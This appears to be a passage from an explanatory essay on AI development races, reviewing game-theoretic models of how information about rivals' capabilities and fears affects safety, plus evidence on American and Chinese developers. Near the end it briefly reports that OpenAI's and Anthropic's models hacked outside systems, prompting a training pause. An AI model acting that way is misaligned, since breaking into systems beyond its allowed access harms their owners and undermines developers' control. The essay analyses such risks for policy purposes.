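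Developers could avoid many of these mistakes without talking to each other, by demanding stronger evidence before they act. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that if good and bad initiatives are equally common and errors are like those in the example, two actors should each wait for an estimate above 0.54, and four should each wait for one above 1. If the five developers all used a threshold of 1, the chance of release would fall from 58 percent to about 11 percent, roughly the same as when each country averages its estimates. A model truly worth +1 would still be released 97 percent of the time.

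*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that a rational actor would make such an adjustment anyway, because its decision matters only if nobody else acts, and in that case the others must have seen reasons not to. But in eight experiments, some of them with elected policymakers, Lewis and colleagues found that participants generally acted too readily on their own information, although the fear of sole responsibility held some back. The adjustment also depends on everyone making it, and a developer can't check another's private bar for acting without knowing something about how that developer judges risk.

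### When information makes a race more dangerous

The best-known argument for ignorance comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score always wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended, and if it doesn't, there is a disaster.

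Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team considers losing as bad as a disaster. The authors then work out how much safety each team chooses when none could do better by changing its own level alone. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Enmity (e) | Maximum skill (μ) | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
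|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

When neither team knows its own skill or the other's, the race is at least as safe as when they know more, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would win it the race. If each knows only its own skill, the weaker teams take the risks, so a disaster is most likely when both teams are weak. If both teams know each other's skill as well as their own, even two strong teams cut corners when they are close together. This full knowledge can make the race either safer or more dangerous than when each team knows only its own skill.

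*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the assumption that the best score always wins. In its model, two states choose how much performance to give up for safety, and the one ahead is more likely to win but not certain to. The size of its advantage depends on what the paper calls decisiveness. A performance lead of 0.1 gives a 52 percent chance of winning when decisiveness is 1, and a 65 percent chance when it is 6.

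In the model, publicly known capabilities are safer than privately known ones unless decisiveness is high. In the plotted case, which has an enmity of 0.9, the two become equally dangerous at a decisiveness of about 6. Learning each other's capabilities makes states compete less if they are far apart, but may lead them to cut safety drastically if they are close. Complete ignorance is at least as safe as private knowledge.

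Nobody has measured how decisive the AI race is. Chinese developers have often caught up within months, which suggests that small leads have not decided much so far. That could change if models start to speed up their own improvement, because a small lead might then grow quickly.

In both models, each side chooses its safety level only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) lets two firms keep changing how fast they develop AI as they watch each other. Safety knowledge grows at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster rises when the leading firm's AI gets too far ahead of that knowledge. A disaster would end both firms' profits.

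The firms race when the risk is low, but when it is high, each has enough reason to slow down so that safety can keep pace. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can last, so the firms' expectations matter. Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint becomes harder if firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm could build up a large lead before its rival noticed. A long delay between training a model and releasing it is therefore a danger in itself, and knowing a rival's capabilities helps the firms hold back in this setting.

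### Knowing what a rival fears is different

All three models concern what developers know about capability. Everyone in them already agrees on how dangerous it is to cut corners or move too fast, so no developer can discover that a rival has misjudged the risk. Developers could share their red lines without revealing what an unreleased AI model can do, so *Racing to the Precipice* is a poor reason to keep them secret.

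Emery-Xu and colleagues come closer to risk judgments when they let states differ in how much they care about disaster. In their model, races become safer on average as states care more, but a cautious state chooses less safety against a careless rival than against another cautious one. They suggest that democracies may be the more cautious states, partly because democracies try harder to avoid casualties in war. We can't infer from this whether Anthropic is more cautious than DeepSeek, and caring about a disaster isn't the same as thinking one is likely.

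Knowing what a rival fears matters most when each side would hold back if it expected the other to do so. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two countries that can either pause work on superintelligence or race, with an assumed 15 percent risk of catastrophe. They pause if both consider losing control bad enough, and race if they fear it too little compared with losing the race. In an intermediate case, called "Trust", both would prefer a joint pause but neither wants to pause alone.

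Suppose each country assigns a value of 10 to a joint pause, 8 to racing while the other pauses, 4 to a joint race, and 0 to pausing while the other races. Each should pause only if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to pause. If each puts that chance at 50 percent, both will race, although both would prefer a joint pause. Reliable evidence of each other's worries could then change what both do.

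Roussel and colleagues also describe a less hopeful case, "Subversion", in which the leading country pauses because it fears a catastrophe, while the trailing country races because it sees a chance to overtake. Better knowledge of the leader's fears would not help much. It might even encourage the trailing country to race, by confirming that the leader will stop.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) is even more pessimistic. In its model, the winner takes almost everything, and a disaster would ruin both sides whoever caused it. The harm from a disaster lowers the payoffs from going first and going second by the same amount, so it does not affect a country's decision about whether to wait. On these assumptions, knowing that a rival was terrified of a disaster would not help predict whether it would slow down.

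The result depends heavily on the assumption that second place is nearly worthless. That assumption doesn't fit today's competition well, because Chinese developers earn money and win users while some months behind, though it might fit a race for a decisive military advantage. Tan also finds that sharing enough of the prize with the loser would remove the incentive to deploy recklessly. If losing would leave a rival with almost nothing, an agreement about who benefits could therefore be more useful than a conversation about each side's fears.

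### Do beliefs about the other country change decisions?

Mistaken beliefs about rivals have changed decisions before. Bostrom and colleagues describe how the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that uranium could produce an enormous explosion and at first vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he told colleagues, which set off the British project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

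Emery-Xu and colleagues give a similar example from the 1950s. Soviet leaders exaggerated their missile production, and the US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead. The Americans had learned the truth by 1961, when they had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. But both examples involve beliefs about what a rival could build, and neither shows what would have happened if the rivals had understood each other's fears of an accident.

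The evidence from AI companies is mostly about capability too. In January 2025, after DeepSeek's R1 model attracted worldwide attention, OpenAI's Sam Altman said his company would bring some releases forward. This is fairly direct evidence that a Chinese model changed an American company's schedule, but it doesn't show that Altman had any view of how DeepSeek judged risk, or that OpenAI cut any safety tests.

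Anthropic makes its restraint depend partly on foreign developers. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, the company concluded that a meaningful pause would need well-resourced developers in several countries to agree. A Fudan University commentary noted the pause proposal's strict conditions. If Anthropic means this, evidence that Zhipu or DeepSeek would join a pause could matter a great deal.

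But some of Anthropic's reasons for competing have little to do with Chinese developers' views. In its May essay, Anthropic argued that democracies must lead in AI because the leading countries can shape the rules for it. A company that wants to keep China's government from setting those rules would still want to stay ahead even if it learned that DeepSeek's managers shared its fears about AI.

American executives also use China as a convenient excuse. Thorbecke observes that they often cite it as the reason they can't stop, although the strongest pressure since ChatGPT seems to have come from other American companies. The Center for American Progress describes "dual AI races", in which companies compete within each country while the two countries compete with each other. An American developer losing customers to an American rival would have a strong reason to hurry even if every Chinese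 company paused.

The leaders of rival American developers backed Dario Amodei's September 2026 call to slow down. The companies could hardly have had a clearer signal that their domestic rivals were worried, or at least wanted to appear so. If ignorance of each other's fears had been the main obstacle, they would probably have slowed down then, but no formal pause followed that month.

They may have needed more time, and the subscribers' antitrust lawsuit gave them a reason to be careful. They could also say they were still waiting for China. But OpenAI and Anthropic paused training that summer after their own models had hacked outside systems, and that pause didn't depend on any Chinese promise.

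There is no clear public case of an American or Chinese developer changing a release because it learned how worried a developer in the other country was. The closest is Moonshot's decision to reduce Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability, but Moonshot may have had other reasons. Current evidence suggests that rivals at home and accidents inside a company matter more. That may be partly because developers have had so little reliable information about foreign views to act on.

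### If the rival turns out to be unworried

An accurate reading of Chinese developers' views might be disappointing. Thorbecke cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year. The other five may have tested in private, but some may not be very concerned about AI risk.

An American who learned that a Chinese developer was unconcerned about a danger would need to know why. If the company had tested carefully and found little danger, its lack of concern would be evidence that the danger was smaller than the American had thought. In the example of the five developers, its low estimate would belong in the average. If the company had never tested for the danger, its opinion would add no evidence, and a good test might change that opinion. If it had found the same danger but expected to profit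 anyway, more tests or talks probably wouldn't help.

A developer that had not looked for the danger would be the easiest to help. Sheehan suggests sharing methods that improve safety much more than capability. He argues that a technique that made a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, for example, would be worth giving even to an adversary. If the developer expected to profit, its rivals would need stronger defences or an agreement they could check. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, wants the United States to use its dialogue with China to prepare ways of verifying such agreements and to draft joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress.

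Ignorance can occasionally be useful. If a developer held back because it wrongly believed its rival was equally worried, it might speed up once it learned the truth. In the example with a two-thirds threshold, a country that thought the other was 70 percent likely to pause would pause too, but would race if better information lowered its estimate to 40 percent.

But this can only happen if somebody starts with a favourable view of the other side, and few American or Chinese leaders seem to. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already said that the Chinese wouldn't pause, so learning that one more Chinese developer was unconcerned would hardly change his mind. He would find it much harder to reconcile what he said with evidence that a Chinese developer had kept a profitable model's weights private because of a test result.
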